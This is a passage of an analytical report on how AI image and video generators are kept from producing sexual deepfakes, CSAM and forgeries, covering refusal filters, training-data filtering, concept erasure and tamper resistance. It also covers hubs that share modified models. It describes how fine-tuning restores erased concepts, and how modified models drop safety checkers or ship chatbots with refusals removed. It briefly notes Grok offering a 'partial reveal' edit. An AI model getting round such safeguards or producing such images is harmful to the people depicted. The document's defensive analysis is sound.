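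ChatGPT and Grok both refused to remove a woman's dress, though Grok offered to change it to underwear or a "partial reveal" instead. ChatGPT did remove a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. It said the difference was that taking off a dress would expose the body, whereas a hijab is a head covering. Later in the exchange, it accepted that exposing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice.

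SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) concludes that these systems decide what to refuse by how much skin an image would show. The refusals are consistent with that, but a chatbot's explanation is weak evidence of how its filters work, because a separate program may have made the decision. The test was also small, and because the women in the pictures were AI-generated, it does not prove that the assistants would unveil a real woman. But Gemini's first answer cited the consent of a woman who did not exist, which suggests that it could not reliably tell real women from generated ones.

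In a letter published in Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a larger test that used photographs. The researcher uploaded pictures of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools, and 22 of them replaced the hijab with invented hair. The other three gave inconsistent results, sometimes with a distorted head covering. A woman who uploads her photo to one of these tools may well have agreed to a flattering work portrait, but not to one without her hijab. A prompt check could not protect her, because she would have asked for nothing objectionable.

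Companies could fix this particular gap by having the filter refuse to remove a hijab, which is as visible as a dress. But what violates someone's dignity depends on the person. Someone might be just as distressed by a picture that puts a glass of wine in her hand or takes away her wheelchair, while another woman who wears a hijab might want it removed from her own photo so she can see herself with a new haircut. A rule against nudity is convenient because so many people object to being undressed by strangers and a classifier can detect nudity, but it misses violations that only some people would recognise.

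### News pictures, talking heads and receipts

The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman on X. The edit had removed her hijab and long-sleeved dress, and the caption read "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE". Nobody has established which software produced the image or whether Odoul made it himself. Much of the harm came after the edit, when a politician used a stranger's body to make a point to his followers, and a filter applied before he posted the image would not have had the caption to analyze.

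The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, analysed 1,326 posts of AI-generated imagery in India. Sexualised depictions of Muslim women drew the most engagement of any category, with 6.7 million interactions, according to Young. The study counted posts, so it measures the audience for this material, not how often hosted services refuse to make it.

For hosted services, the best figure on political content comes from OpenAI's Sora 2 test, in which the filters missed fewer than one in 20 of the forbidden political persuasion videos. But a fake clip of a flooded polling station can deceive voters without urging them to vote for anything. None of the six categories in OpenAI's results covers faked news, impersonation or fraud, partly because OpenAI graded each video by its content. A grader who sees only the flooded polling station cannot tell whether the clip was made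 for a disaster drill or to keep voters at home.

A filter cannot tell whether a company will use a clip of an invented presenter reading a bulletin to train its staff or a propagandist will post it as the evening news. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in the Sora 2 system card, which describes some deceptive content as "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers". It relied on labels showing a video's origin to reduce the remaining risk, but 404 Media found that websites could remove Sora's visible watermark within seconds.

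A service could refuse all realistic pictures of politicians and public events, but that would also block much satire and commentary. Courts have faced the same conflict. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes after X sued on free speech grounds.

Forged documents are even harder for a filter to catch, because the forger's request often looks ordinary. A service can refuse to draw passports and banknotes, which few people have a good reason to want, but it can't reasonably refuse receipts, invoices and letters, which small businesses design every day. This may partly explain why the Images 2.5 filters blocked so few of the prompts about wrongdoing. An employer who suspects a receipt can compare it with a bank statement, which the image service doesn't have.

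Fred Heiding of Harvard University recommends that platforms such as Sora require verified identification so that authorities can trace illegal behaviour. A service still would not know how a user planned to use a picture, but fraudsters would face a greater risk of being caught. Heiding concedes that users would lose some anonymity. Some of them have good reasons to want it, such as satirists in countries that jail people for satire.

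### Refusing without settling consent

A filter can be useful without judging consent. A hosted service can refuse every sexualised edit of a real person, whoever asks, so it doesn't need to know whether that person agreed. Sora worked roughly like this. Enrolling let other people put you in a video, but the filters were meant to block sexual videos even of people who had enrolled. They caught nearly all such videos in OpenAI's test, so classifiers can enforce this rule fairly well.

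A blanket ban also refuses people who have consent. An adult performer cannot use the service to make promotional pictures of herself, and a shop may be unable to show lingerie on a model it has hired. Whether the ban is justified depends on the harm on each side. Let h be the harm of one abusive edit, c the harm of refusing one consensual edit, and p the share of requests that are consensual. A blanket ban does less harm than allowing everything if (1 − p)h is greater than pc. If a fake nude does 100 times as much harm as refusing a consensual edit, the ban is better unless more than about 99% of requests are consensual.

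I would not rely heavily on the number 100, but the ratio would have to be far lower to change the conclusion for nudify requests.

The ban still requires the service to recognise a real person, but the service can treat every realistic face as a real person's. It would then also refuse a few pictures of people who do not exist.

The tradeoff is different for political pictures and paperwork. Most people who ask for an invoice template or a cartoon of a minister mean no harm, and refusing them all would stop a small number of frauds but block a great deal of legitimate speech and work.

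## Removing harmful capabilities from the model itself

Someone who runs a downloaded model decides which checks to keep, so a check that blocks sexualised edits works only if the user leaves it in place. The developer can still try to make the model itself bad at producing forbidden images by leaving them out of the training data, retraining the finished model to stop producing them, or making it hard for others to retrain the model to produce them.

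How well these methods work depends on how much effort an abuser needs. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines that effort as t₁ + t₂ × Q, where t₁ is the time it takes to modify the model, t₂ is the time it takes to generate and check one picture, and Q is the number of pictures an abuser must generate for a 95% chance of getting what he wants. Users of a hosted service usually cannot modify the model, so t₁ is zero and the developer has to make Q very large. With an open-weight model, a large Q achieves little if people can modify the model in under an hour, as they usually can now. Ideally, modifying it would take about as much effort as training a new one.

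### Filtering the training data

Removing CSAM from a training set is necessary but not enough, because generators can combine things that appear separately in their training data. A model trained on pictures of zebras and pictures of bicycles can produce a picture of a zebra on a bicycle. Similarly, a model trained on family photographs and adult pornography may be able to produce abuse images unlike anything in its data. Thorn and other child safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have promised to follow their recommendations.

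A developer can remove either the children or the sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested the removal of children, partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They tried more than 20 automatic detectors on two sets of captioned pictures that people had labelled by hand. On the first set, the best detector combined a model that analyzes the picture with a long list of words for children. It found 93.9% of the images that showed a child, but also flagged 35% of the images that did not. Some of these errors came from the word list, which included "brat" and so flagged any image with "celebration" in its caption. The best detector that used only the picture wrongly flagged 10.9% of the images without children and found 87.9% of those with them.

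A miss rate of about 6% leaves many pictures of children in a large dataset. The English part of LAION-5B has about two billion images. If 7% of them show children, as in the smaller of the researchers' two training datasets, that is 140 million pictures, and a detector that finds 93.9% of them would miss about 8.5 million. It would also discard many pictures without children. In the smaller dataset, the detector removed 27% of all pictures, and roughly three in four of those showed no child.

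Running the detector over 34 million images took eight high-end processors nine days. Two billion images would take the same processors almost a year and a half, which is a lot of computing for a university but not for a large AI company.

To find out whether the leftover pictures matter, the researchers trained image generators from scratch, using Stable Diffusion's design, on datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. For each dataset, they trained one version on all the images and another on those left after filtering. Nobody can lawfully test such a model by making CSAM, so they asked for a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, and paid people to judge the results.

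*Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that filtered models needed between seven and twelve prompts for a 95% chance of a picture that raters accepted, at most about ten more than unfiltered models needed. A model that needed twelve prompts still succeeded on more than one in five. Filtering did raise the apparent age of the children in the pictures, which raters put at an average of about seven and a half for the unfiltered models and about fifteen for the filtered ones.

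A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the difference. The filtered models then needed at most one more prompt than the unfiltered ones, and the age gap shrank to about three years. When the researchers trained the models to depict a particular child, filtering made no measurable difference, though that test covered only three children and used five raters.

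Even if a perfect detector removed every harmful image from a model's training data, fine-tuning could still teach the model to produce such images. To imitate perfect filtering, researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon from November 2022. The model is older than the character, so Sprigatito cannot have been in its training data. No prompt they tried produced it. After fine-tuning, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 attempts.

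Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. The conclusion about open-weight models is right for people who fine-tune them, but someone who downloads a filtered model and only types prompts faces the same obstacle as the user of a hosted one. On a hosted service, the extra prompts a filtered model requires also add to the risk of a suspended account. Still, Creţu told Koltermann that filtering does not make such pictures hard enough to generate "to stop a determined user", and her results support that.

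The experiment's main weakness is that it used glasses as a stand-in for sexual content. Glasses sit on faces, so the test provides little evidence about bodies or poses, and nobody knows whether a model combines children with sexual content more or less easily than with glasses. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

Filtering had side effects too. On the larger dataset, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds and more often drew women as if in a painting. On both datasets, it made mothers look older. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others, so the side effects come partly from the absence of children in the training data, not just from the detector's mistakes. A more drastic filter can work better. OpenAI trained a version of its GLIDE model on data without people, and its researchers could not get it to draw people at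 all. But few customers would want such a model.

### How much the last few unsafe pictures matter

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, varied the training data in smaller doses. They trained the same image generator on seven datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, a category that included violence, hate and self-harm as well as sexual content. Each model then received the same 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were attempts to get something unsafe. These are the results for the four datasets of about eight million images:

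| Unsafe share of the training data | Unsafe share of the generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Raising the share of unsafe data from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A filter that removes most unsafe pictures but leaves them as 1% or 2% of the data therefore loses much of the possible benefit.

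The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when the researchers mixed them into eight million pictures and 26.2% when they mixed them into one million. The 8.5 million leftover pictures would make up only about 0.6% of what remained of a two-billion-image dataset. In the larger dataset that Creţu and colleagues trained on, the detector did worse and the leftovers came to about 2%. The two experiments filtered different things, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that a small share of leftover images is enough for a model to keep a capability.

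Even the model trained on no unsafe pictures produced a lot of unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues traced part of this to the text encoder, which other developers had already trained on web material. When they used SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to avoid unsafe meanings, the share of unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. A developer who filters pictures carefully but uses an ordinary encoder, as most do, therefore reintroduces some of the problem. It is uncertain exactly how much unsafe output remains, because "no unsafe pictures" means only that an automatic classifier found none, and the four classifiers that graded the output gave estimates ranging from about 9% to 19%.

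Some of the results favour filtering. Harmless prompts led to unsafe pictures only about 1% of the time whatever the training data, and standard measures of image quality did not change, so most users would never notice the filter. Those measures are averages, though, and would probably miss something like the older mothers. Filtering also reduced sexual content and nudity more reliably than the other categories. Removing the unsafe 1.2% cut nudity from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7%, while hateful images showed no clear trend. That makes sense, because a model has to learn what a naked body looks like from pictures, whereas a humiliating scene can consist entirely of ordinary objects and people.

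Filtering became less effective after further training. The researchers fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 visually appealing pictures, none of which their classifier flagged as unsafe. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that the model became better at drawing, so the classifiers recognised more of what it drew. The filtered models stayed safer than the unfiltered ones, but a developer who tests a model before its final round of training will underestimate how much unsafe output it produces.

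### Why so few people used Stable Diffusion 2

The best real-world evidence for filtering comes from Stable Diffusion 2, the version trained on filtered data. Kamachee and colleagues searched a large model hub for sexual images made with each generation of Stable Diffusion and counted the modified models users had published there.

| | Search hits for sexual images | Modified models tagged as sexual | Other modified models (calculated) |
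|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 (unfiltered) | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (filtered) | 128 | 186 | About 930 |
| SDXL (filtering unknown) | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

The hub shows no more than 100,000 results for a search, so the real gap in images is probably even larger. But the last column, which follows from the ratios that Kamachee and colleagues published, suggests another explanation, that version 2 was unpopular in general. It has about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer variants of every other kind. Relative to its general popularity, version 2 attracted about two and a half times fewer sexual variants than version 1, a real difference but far smaller than the one between 128 and 179,000.

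The filter may have caused some of version 2's general unpopularity. One user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it could not generate sexual content, and those people may have taken their harmless projects elsewhere too. But others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, so adapters made for version 1 did not work with version 2. Kamachee and colleagues mention changes in the model's design and the community's tastes as possible causes.

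Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual images with SDXL, which it released in July 2023 after the complaints. The company's technical report does not discuss the matter, so Kamachee and colleagues infer this largely from the return of sexual content. SDXL is therefore weaker evidence for filtering than it first seems, because the rise in sexual images cannot be both the main reason to think that filtering stopped and independent proof of what happens when it stops.

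These figures are consistent with the finding that fine-tuning easily restores what a filter removed. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person can do with a filtered model, while the hub's statistics show what a large number of people chose to do. In late 2022, someone who wanted sexual pictures could teach version 2 to make them or keep using version 1. Almost everyone chose version 1, which was easier. So even when a capability is easy to restore, people may not restore it if they have an easier alternative.

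This also limits what we can infer about harm from the low figures for version 2. Most of the people who avoided it made sexual images with another model instead. If version 1 had never existed, more people would have fine-tuned version 2, and if one of them had published the result, thousands of others could have used it without doing their own fine-tuning. Filtering is therefore likely to prevent the most abuse when a developer applies it to a model that is clearly better than the unfiltered ones already available.

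Filtering of training data has to be thorough. Alibaba says in one sentence of its technical report for Wan 2.1, an open-weight video generator, that it scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it. People still widely use the model to make sexual videos. Alibaba has not published the score above which it removed material, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter let too much through or users later trained the model on sexual content.

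### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Filtering the training data requires a developer to retrain the model from scratch. Concept erasure takes much less computation because it starts with the finished model and changes how it responds to certain words. One standard method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023.

ESD uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. For a given noisy picture, let ε₀ be the noise the original model estimates without a prompt, and ε_c its estimate when the prompt names the unwanted concept, such as nudity. The difference ε_c − ε₀ is what the word adds. ESD trains the new model, whose own estimate for that word is ε_new, to minimise

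‖ε_new − [ε₀ − η(ε_c − ε₀)]‖²

where η sets the strength of the erasure. The minus sign in front of η does the work. Suppose that at one point in the picture ε₀ is 0.5 and ε_c is 0.7, so the word "nudity" pushes the estimate up by 0.2. With η = 1, the new model learns to answer 0.3, which pushes the picture equally far in the opposite direction. Training needs only the word and noisy pictures that the model generates itself, so a developer does not have to collect any forbidden images.

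*Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that models treated with ESD often still produced nudity, and suggests this is because the single word "nudity" does not cover the many other ways to describe a naked person. The study also found that erasure methods often made models worse at following harmless prompts.

In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues measured such damage when they used ESD to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from writing offensive words in its pictures. The average number of letter changes needed to correct the harmless text rose from 9.1 to 14.5, and the offensive text deteriorated less by the same measure. A standard score for how well a picture matches its prompt fell by 18%. This was a hard test, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 could barely write to begin with and ESD's inventors had designed it to remove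 things like nudity and painting styles. But it shows that erasing one ability can damage related abilities more than the target.

Fine-tuning a model often brings back content that was erased from it, even when nobody intends this. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* that leading erasure methods largely lost their effect after fine-tuning, even when the training data contained nothing unsafe. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported the same problem and warned that it also affects companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. A furniture shop that fine-tunes such a model on its own catalogue could weaken the safeguards without knowing it.

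Erasure does little to stop someone who wants the content back. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, used ESD to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the model on imitations of his paintings. The style returned within 100 training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. Explicit content also returned quickly. They write that, for an attacker, fine-tuning an erased model is essentially the same as fine-tuning one with nothing erased.

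The reason seems to be that erasure mostly cuts the link between a word and a concept but leaves the concept in place. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports finding internal representations of harmful content in erased models. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a harmful picture when given one of these representations, so the erased and original models still represented the content in much the same way.

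A model can therefore look much safer without being any harder to retrain. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), adding random noise to the ESD procedure cut a score for nudity in the pictures from 0.41 to 0.22. A score for how long the model took to relearn harmful content barely changed, from 538 to 524. A developer who counts forbidden pictures at release learns very little about how long the erasure will last. How often erased content returns depends on the method, the new data and the length of the fine-tuning, so there is no single figure for it.

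### Making a model hard to retrain

Some researchers have tried to make relearning itself slow, which raises t₁ in the formula for an abuser's effort. GIFT, the method that Abdalla and colleagues propose, alternates between two kinds of training. In one, the model trains on harmless pictures in the ordinary way, to keep its general ability. In the other, it trains on examples of the unwanted concept and minimises

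−‖ε̂ − ε‖² + β × N

The first term is the usual training error with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at generating these pictures. N measures how far the signals inside the network are from random noise while it processes the unwanted concept, so minimising N scrambles those signals. β sets how much weight N gets.

The second term is included because a network can produce a bad final picture and still hold information about the unwanted input. If x is that input, z the signals in an inner layer and y the output, then z always holds at least as much information about x as y does. This is written I(x; z) ≥ I(x; y), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A method that spoils only y can leave z intact, and fine-tuning can then rebuild the path from z to y. Scrambling z removes the information that fine-tuning would use.

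In the Van Gogh test, GIFT blocked the style completely for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy the pictures in the attacker's training set, but it could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. With an older method, IMMA, the model produced noise throughout, but IMMA badly damaged the model's ability to learn harmless things.

Kamachee and colleagues cite the GIFT defence as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. Abdalla and colleagues show no results beyond 2,500 steps, so the figure marks the end of their test rather than the point at which the defence failed. Their evidence at that point consists of sample pictures. The test was also short, given that Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps of a lighter kind of fine-tuning in 16 minutes on one processor. GIFT has so far removed only one concept at a time from an old model, and Abdalla and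 colleagues acknowledge that better attacks might defeat it.

Li and colleagues use a different approach in their method, ResAlign. While they train the model to be safe, they simulate many kinds of fine-tuning that later users might do and penalise any harmful content that would return. Following every step of every simulation would take far too much computing power, so they use an approximation based on the Moreau envelope. In general, for a model with parameters θ, this means finding the parameters φ that minimise

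F(φ) + ‖φ − θ‖² / 2γ

where F is the error on the new user's data and γ controls how far the model may move. The solution is a model that has learned the new task while staying close to the old one, which is roughly where a real user's fine-tuning would end up. This suits the furniture shop better than the determined abuser, because an abuser can keep going until the model has moved a long way.

How far ahead the developer simulates matters a great deal, as *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, October 2026) illustrates. The paper addresses a related problem. People can add almost invisible changes to their photographs before posting them, to disrupt AI editing. Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to strengthen this effect, so that protected pictures came out as harsh patterns. They then tried to remove the protection with further training.

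Without resistance to tampering, the protection disappeared after one pass through the attacker's training pictures. Simulating the first three to five steps of an attack during training did not help. When the researchers also simulated a much longer attack, the protection lasted through all 20 passes they tested. They argue that the later steps of an attack push the parameters in a different direction from the first few, so preparing a model only for the early steps leaves it vulnerable to the later ones.

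The defence more than tripled the model's error in reproducing ordinary, unprotected pictures, which would affect every user. It was not tested against an attack designed to beat it, and it was assumed that the attacker could not obtain the original, unprotected parts of the model. Anyone can download those parts for the models already in circulation. Kang and colleagues describe their result as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

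A delay can still help, because someone who wants to make fake nudes of a classmate is unlikely to spend weeks retraining a model. But once one person has retrained it and shared the result, everyone else can download it. None of these methods has yet made retraining nearly as expensive as building a new model, the standard Creţu and colleagues suggest.

### What the developers of open video models disclose

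Developers could already use several of these imperfect safeguards. To find out whether they do, Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on a large hub in October 2025. They also wrote to all the developers and received one brief reply, about CogVideoX.

| Safeguard | Models (of ten) for which the developer mentions it | What the developers disclose |
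|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content out of the training data | 2 | One sentence for Wan; an email about CogVideoX, without details |
| Concept erasure or resistance to tampering | 0 | Nothing |
| Testing whether the model can make sexual content | 2 | A description of hostile testing for Cosmos, including for CSAM; an email about CogVideoX, without details |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | Nothing |
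| A ban on non-consensual intimate imagery in the licence | 5 | Between one sentence and two sections |

The most common safeguard is the licence, which does not change the model itself. Releasing a model in stages would be relatively easy, at least for a large company. The company could run the model as a hosted service for a few months, see what people try to make with it, and retrain it before publishing the weights. After publication, it can no longer correct the copies that people have downloaded.

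A developer that doesn't mention filtering its data may still have done so. Kamachee and colleagues read only reports in English, so they may have missed some disclosures by developers who work mainly in other languages. Companies also have a reason not to describe their filters, since doing so gives critics something to attack. Creţu made a similar complaint to Koltermann about both hosted and open models, saying that many companies publicly support the child safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have put in place or how well they work.

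None of the developers reports testing its model after fine-tuning, not even the developer of Cosmos, which had the most thorough tests of the ten. Tests of the original model don't cover modified versions, which account for much of the abuse. Developers can test for this, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it fine-tuned its open-weight language models for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous they could become.

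## How open models are modified, shared and packaged into abuse tools

Someone can make a fake nude with an open-weight model without knowing what a model is, because more skilled people have already done the technical work in stages. A developer publishes a general-purpose model, another person adapts it, a model hub distributes the adapted version, and an app or a free web page runs it for anyone who visits.

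### How good an open model has to be

An open model can be good enough for abuse without matching the best hosted service. Public rankings of image generators usually come from asking people which of two pictures, made from the same prompt, they prefer. Models gain votes for attractive lighting, legible text and following long instructions closely. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs a recognisable face on a plausible body, which a low-ranked model may be able to produce.

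People who adapt models for prohibited uses mostly start from old ones. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) catalogued 23,947 of the adapted models, and the makers of 22,135 named the base model. About 86% of those derive from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 or SDXL, all released by July 2023. Only 1,960 used a FLUX model, 830 used Z-Image and 148 used Qwen-Image. Older models have had longer to accumulate adapters, so these shares don't measure current preferences. But restricting new models would not remove the many tools that already exist for models anyone can still download.

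Newer open models can edit photographs, which matters more for victims who are not public figures. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that seven of nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, undressed a woman in an image in response to a plain request. Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The difference between hosted and open models on this task therefore has more to do with refusals than with ability.

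The clearest sign for video is the widespread sexual use of Wan 2.1. Wang and colleagues excluded models that only make video or only edit existing pictures, so their total leaves out Wan and many of the tools best suited to undressing someone in a photograph.

Many households own or could buy the necessary hardware. Stable Diffusion 1 and its adapters run on an ordinary gaming computer, but larger models need more memory. A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes, more than gaming graphics cards usually hold. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter takes up 10 gigabytes but loses some quality. People without a suitable computer can rent one by the hour or use a website that runs the model for them.

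### The chain from developer to user

| Link | What it contributes | Skill and money needed | Safeguard lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A general-purpose model with public weights | A specialist team and a large computing budget | The owner's view of requests and power to suspend accounts |
| Modifier | An adapter or altered model for one purpose | Some practice and a good home computer | Often, whatever data filtering or concept erasure had achieved |
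| Model hub | Storage, search and popularity rankings | A free account, in most cases | The chance to withdraw a file, once other sites have copied it |
| Hosted copy or app | A web page that runs the model | Modest programming skill and rented computing | Prompt checks and output classifiers, unless the operator adds them |
| User | A photograph or a description | A browser and sometimes a small payment | The delay and effort that might have put them off |

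Modifying a model used to require more expertise. According to Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), programs with graphical interfaces let people personalise models without advanced technical skills. The study found that adapters made up 94% of the items published by January 2025 on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image generation. The share was similar among the models that Wang and colleagues catalogued, where 22,806 of 23,947 (95%) were LoRA adapters. People who build tools for prohibited uses seem to work much as everyone else on the hubs does, which makes it hard to restrict the technique without also restricting hobbyists.

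The choices of whoever modified a model can shape its images even when the user doesn't ask for them. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most popular standalone models on Civitai with only the word "woman", then only the word "man". The models mostly drew the women naked, while the men often appeared in professional clothes. The test was small, but it suggests that checking prompts for sexual words would miss some of the nude images these models produce.

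Modified models rarely keep the optional safety checker. Wang and colleagues found it in only 45 of the 1,141 standalone models in their collection, and the makers of eight of those 45 explained how to turn it off. Adapters don't include a checker, so the program that loads them determines whether the images are checked.

### What Wang and colleagues counted

Wang and colleagues looked for models whose makers advertise them for uses that hubs prohibit. They read the rules of seven hubs and sorted everything that any of them bans or restricts into ten categories with 17 subcategories. They drew 99 search terms from the rules and entered them into the search engines of the seven hubs and an eighth site, an archive that publishes no content rules. The searches found 42,906 candidate models, published between October 2022 and May 2026.

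GPT-5 then classified each model using its title, tags, description and sample pictures. It first identified 28,948 models that could generate images from text, then labeled each with any prohibited uses its page advertised. The researchers kept only GPT-5's highest-confidence labels, which left 23,947 models with at least one label.

Two people checked random samples of 500 at each stage. In the first stage, GPT-5 made no false identifications but missed about one in ten image generators. In the second, it was 90% accurate. About 88% of the labels it assigned were right, and it found about 94% of those it should have assigned. Some of the errors came from mistaking warnings for advertisements. For example, GPT-5 listed one model under political misinformation even though its description discouraged people from using it for political manipulation.

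Wang and colleagues searched for terms such as "nudify" and "weapon", which skewed their sample toward prohibited models. The 83% of image generators that received a label therefore does not show how common such models are on the hubs. The researchers describe their total as a lower bound because the search would miss models whose makers avoided those terms.

This study counts a use as "harmful" if at least one hub restricts it. That includes copyright infringement and lawful adult content, which make up much of the total.

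| Advertised use | Models | Share of all 23,947 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, camera angles or props | 17,499 | 73% |
| Explicit anatomy, fluids or fetishes | 9,623 | 40% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 9,065 | 38% |
| Sexual content in a realistic style | 5,934 | 25% |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 1,105 | 4.6% |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | 949 | 4.0% |
| Likenesses of real people | 935 | 3.9% |
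| Spam and deception | 58 | 0.2% |
| Political misinformation | 20 | 0.1% |

A model can appear in several rows. Only three of the seven hubs restrict the use in the top row, and Civitai, which hosts the most models in the study, isn't one of them. An adapter that draws a cartoon character in a suggestive pose can therefore count as harmful without breaking the sexual content rules of the site where it was published, though it may break copyright rules if a film studio owns the character.

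The 1,105 models advertised for depicting minors in sexual contexts are a much smaller and far more serious group. The published count doesn't separate drawn characters from realistic ones, so it doesn't show how many of these models could produce a convincing picture of an actual child.

The small numbers for deception are not reassuring either, because counting specialised models mostly detects abuse that requires them. A general-purpose model can already draw a politician at a podium or a flooded polling station, so a propagandist has little need for a special adapter.

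The researchers also tested whether the modified models produce what their makers advertise. They generated pictures with 170 of them and 18 of their base models, and had another AI model rate the pictures' harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts matching their advertised purpose, the modified models scored 3.42, or 3.49 with the activating words their makers recommend, while the base models scored 3.07. The adapters increased the harmfulness, but the base models already produced fairly harmful pictures. The test used only two prompts for each subcategory, too few to show much about any one kind of abuse.

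### Copies, sellers and software projects

The total of 23,947 counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate entry. Hubs label 9,760 of the entries (40.76%) as mirrored from elsewhere. Excluding those leaves 14,187, but some of these are still versions of the same model, and some of the excluded mirrors may be the only surviving copy of a model.

All 8,318 entries on the archive site came from other hubs. Wang and colleagues found that Civitai had removed 997 of these models, but they were still available through the archive. Those 997 make up 11.99% of the archive's entries and about 4% of all the models in the study. The study reports the 11.99% as the share of models that remain accessible after a ban, but it doesn't measure how often a removal succeeds because it leaves out removed models that nobody archived.

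Still, 997 models survived, which shows that removal by one hub can have limited effect. The archive directs many of its users to files stored on Hugging Face, where the researchers traced 3,820 files to 942 collections uploaded by 424 accounts. About four in five of the collections had a missing or empty description. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and users are unlikely to report a file when nothing identifies what it is.

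The 424 accounts are few enough that a moderation team could review them by hand. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, so that other hubs can recognise the same files. That should work well against bulk archives, which store exact copies, but it would work less well against someone determined to modify a model, because retraining or merging it produces a new file with a new fingerprint.

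Some people who modify models make money by linking to subscription pages that sell fuller versions of a free model, sets of finished pictures or made-to-order adapters. The largest group of connected models that Wang and colleagues found had 668 entries on three hubs. Nearly all of them shared an order form, which listed 649 characters and art styles with prices, or a document showing 914 completed commissions. These models mostly concerned pornography and fictional characters, so the group is better evidence of a market in custom adapters than of a trade in abuse of real people. But a customer with no technical skill could use the same arrangement to pay for an adapter of someone they know.

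The researchers found 1,102 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models from the collection, but these projects used only 216 of its 23,947 models. Most of the projects that the researchers could classify were general tools, such as programs for building image-generation workflows, and many of these probably include a model only because it is popular. Wang and colleagues identified 15 projects designed for harmful services. One combined a chatbot whose refusals had been removed with a sexual image model, and its role-play characters included a girl described as 17.

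Commercial computing services may matter more than GitHub. One company that runs image models for other businesses offered 3,928 of the catalogued models through its API. An app maker who uses such a service doesn't need a graphics card or a copy of the model. The company could check each request, but it doesn't publish how often people use these models, so outsiders don't know how many requests it would have to check.

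### Adapters that copy real people

An adapter trained on photographs of one person lets a user put that person in any scene the base model can generate. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched public model descriptions on Hugging Face and Civitai for such adapters and similar model variants. They found almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total since November 2022.

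*Deepfakes on Demand* found that 96% of the deepfake models it identified targeted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many of the models' descriptions indicated that they were for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). According to the paper, a consumer-grade computer is enough to make such a model.

Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar number, estimating that about 15% of the adapters on Civitai, or roughly 33,000, copied particular individuals. The two studies relied partly on the same site's records, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes a large counting error less likely.

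The 35,000 models were downloaded fifteen million times, an average of about 430 times each, but neither study could measure what people did with the files. Someone who downloaded a model might have used it to make hundreds of sexual pictures, a harmless birthday card for a fan, or nothing at all, and the person it depicts has no way to find out which.

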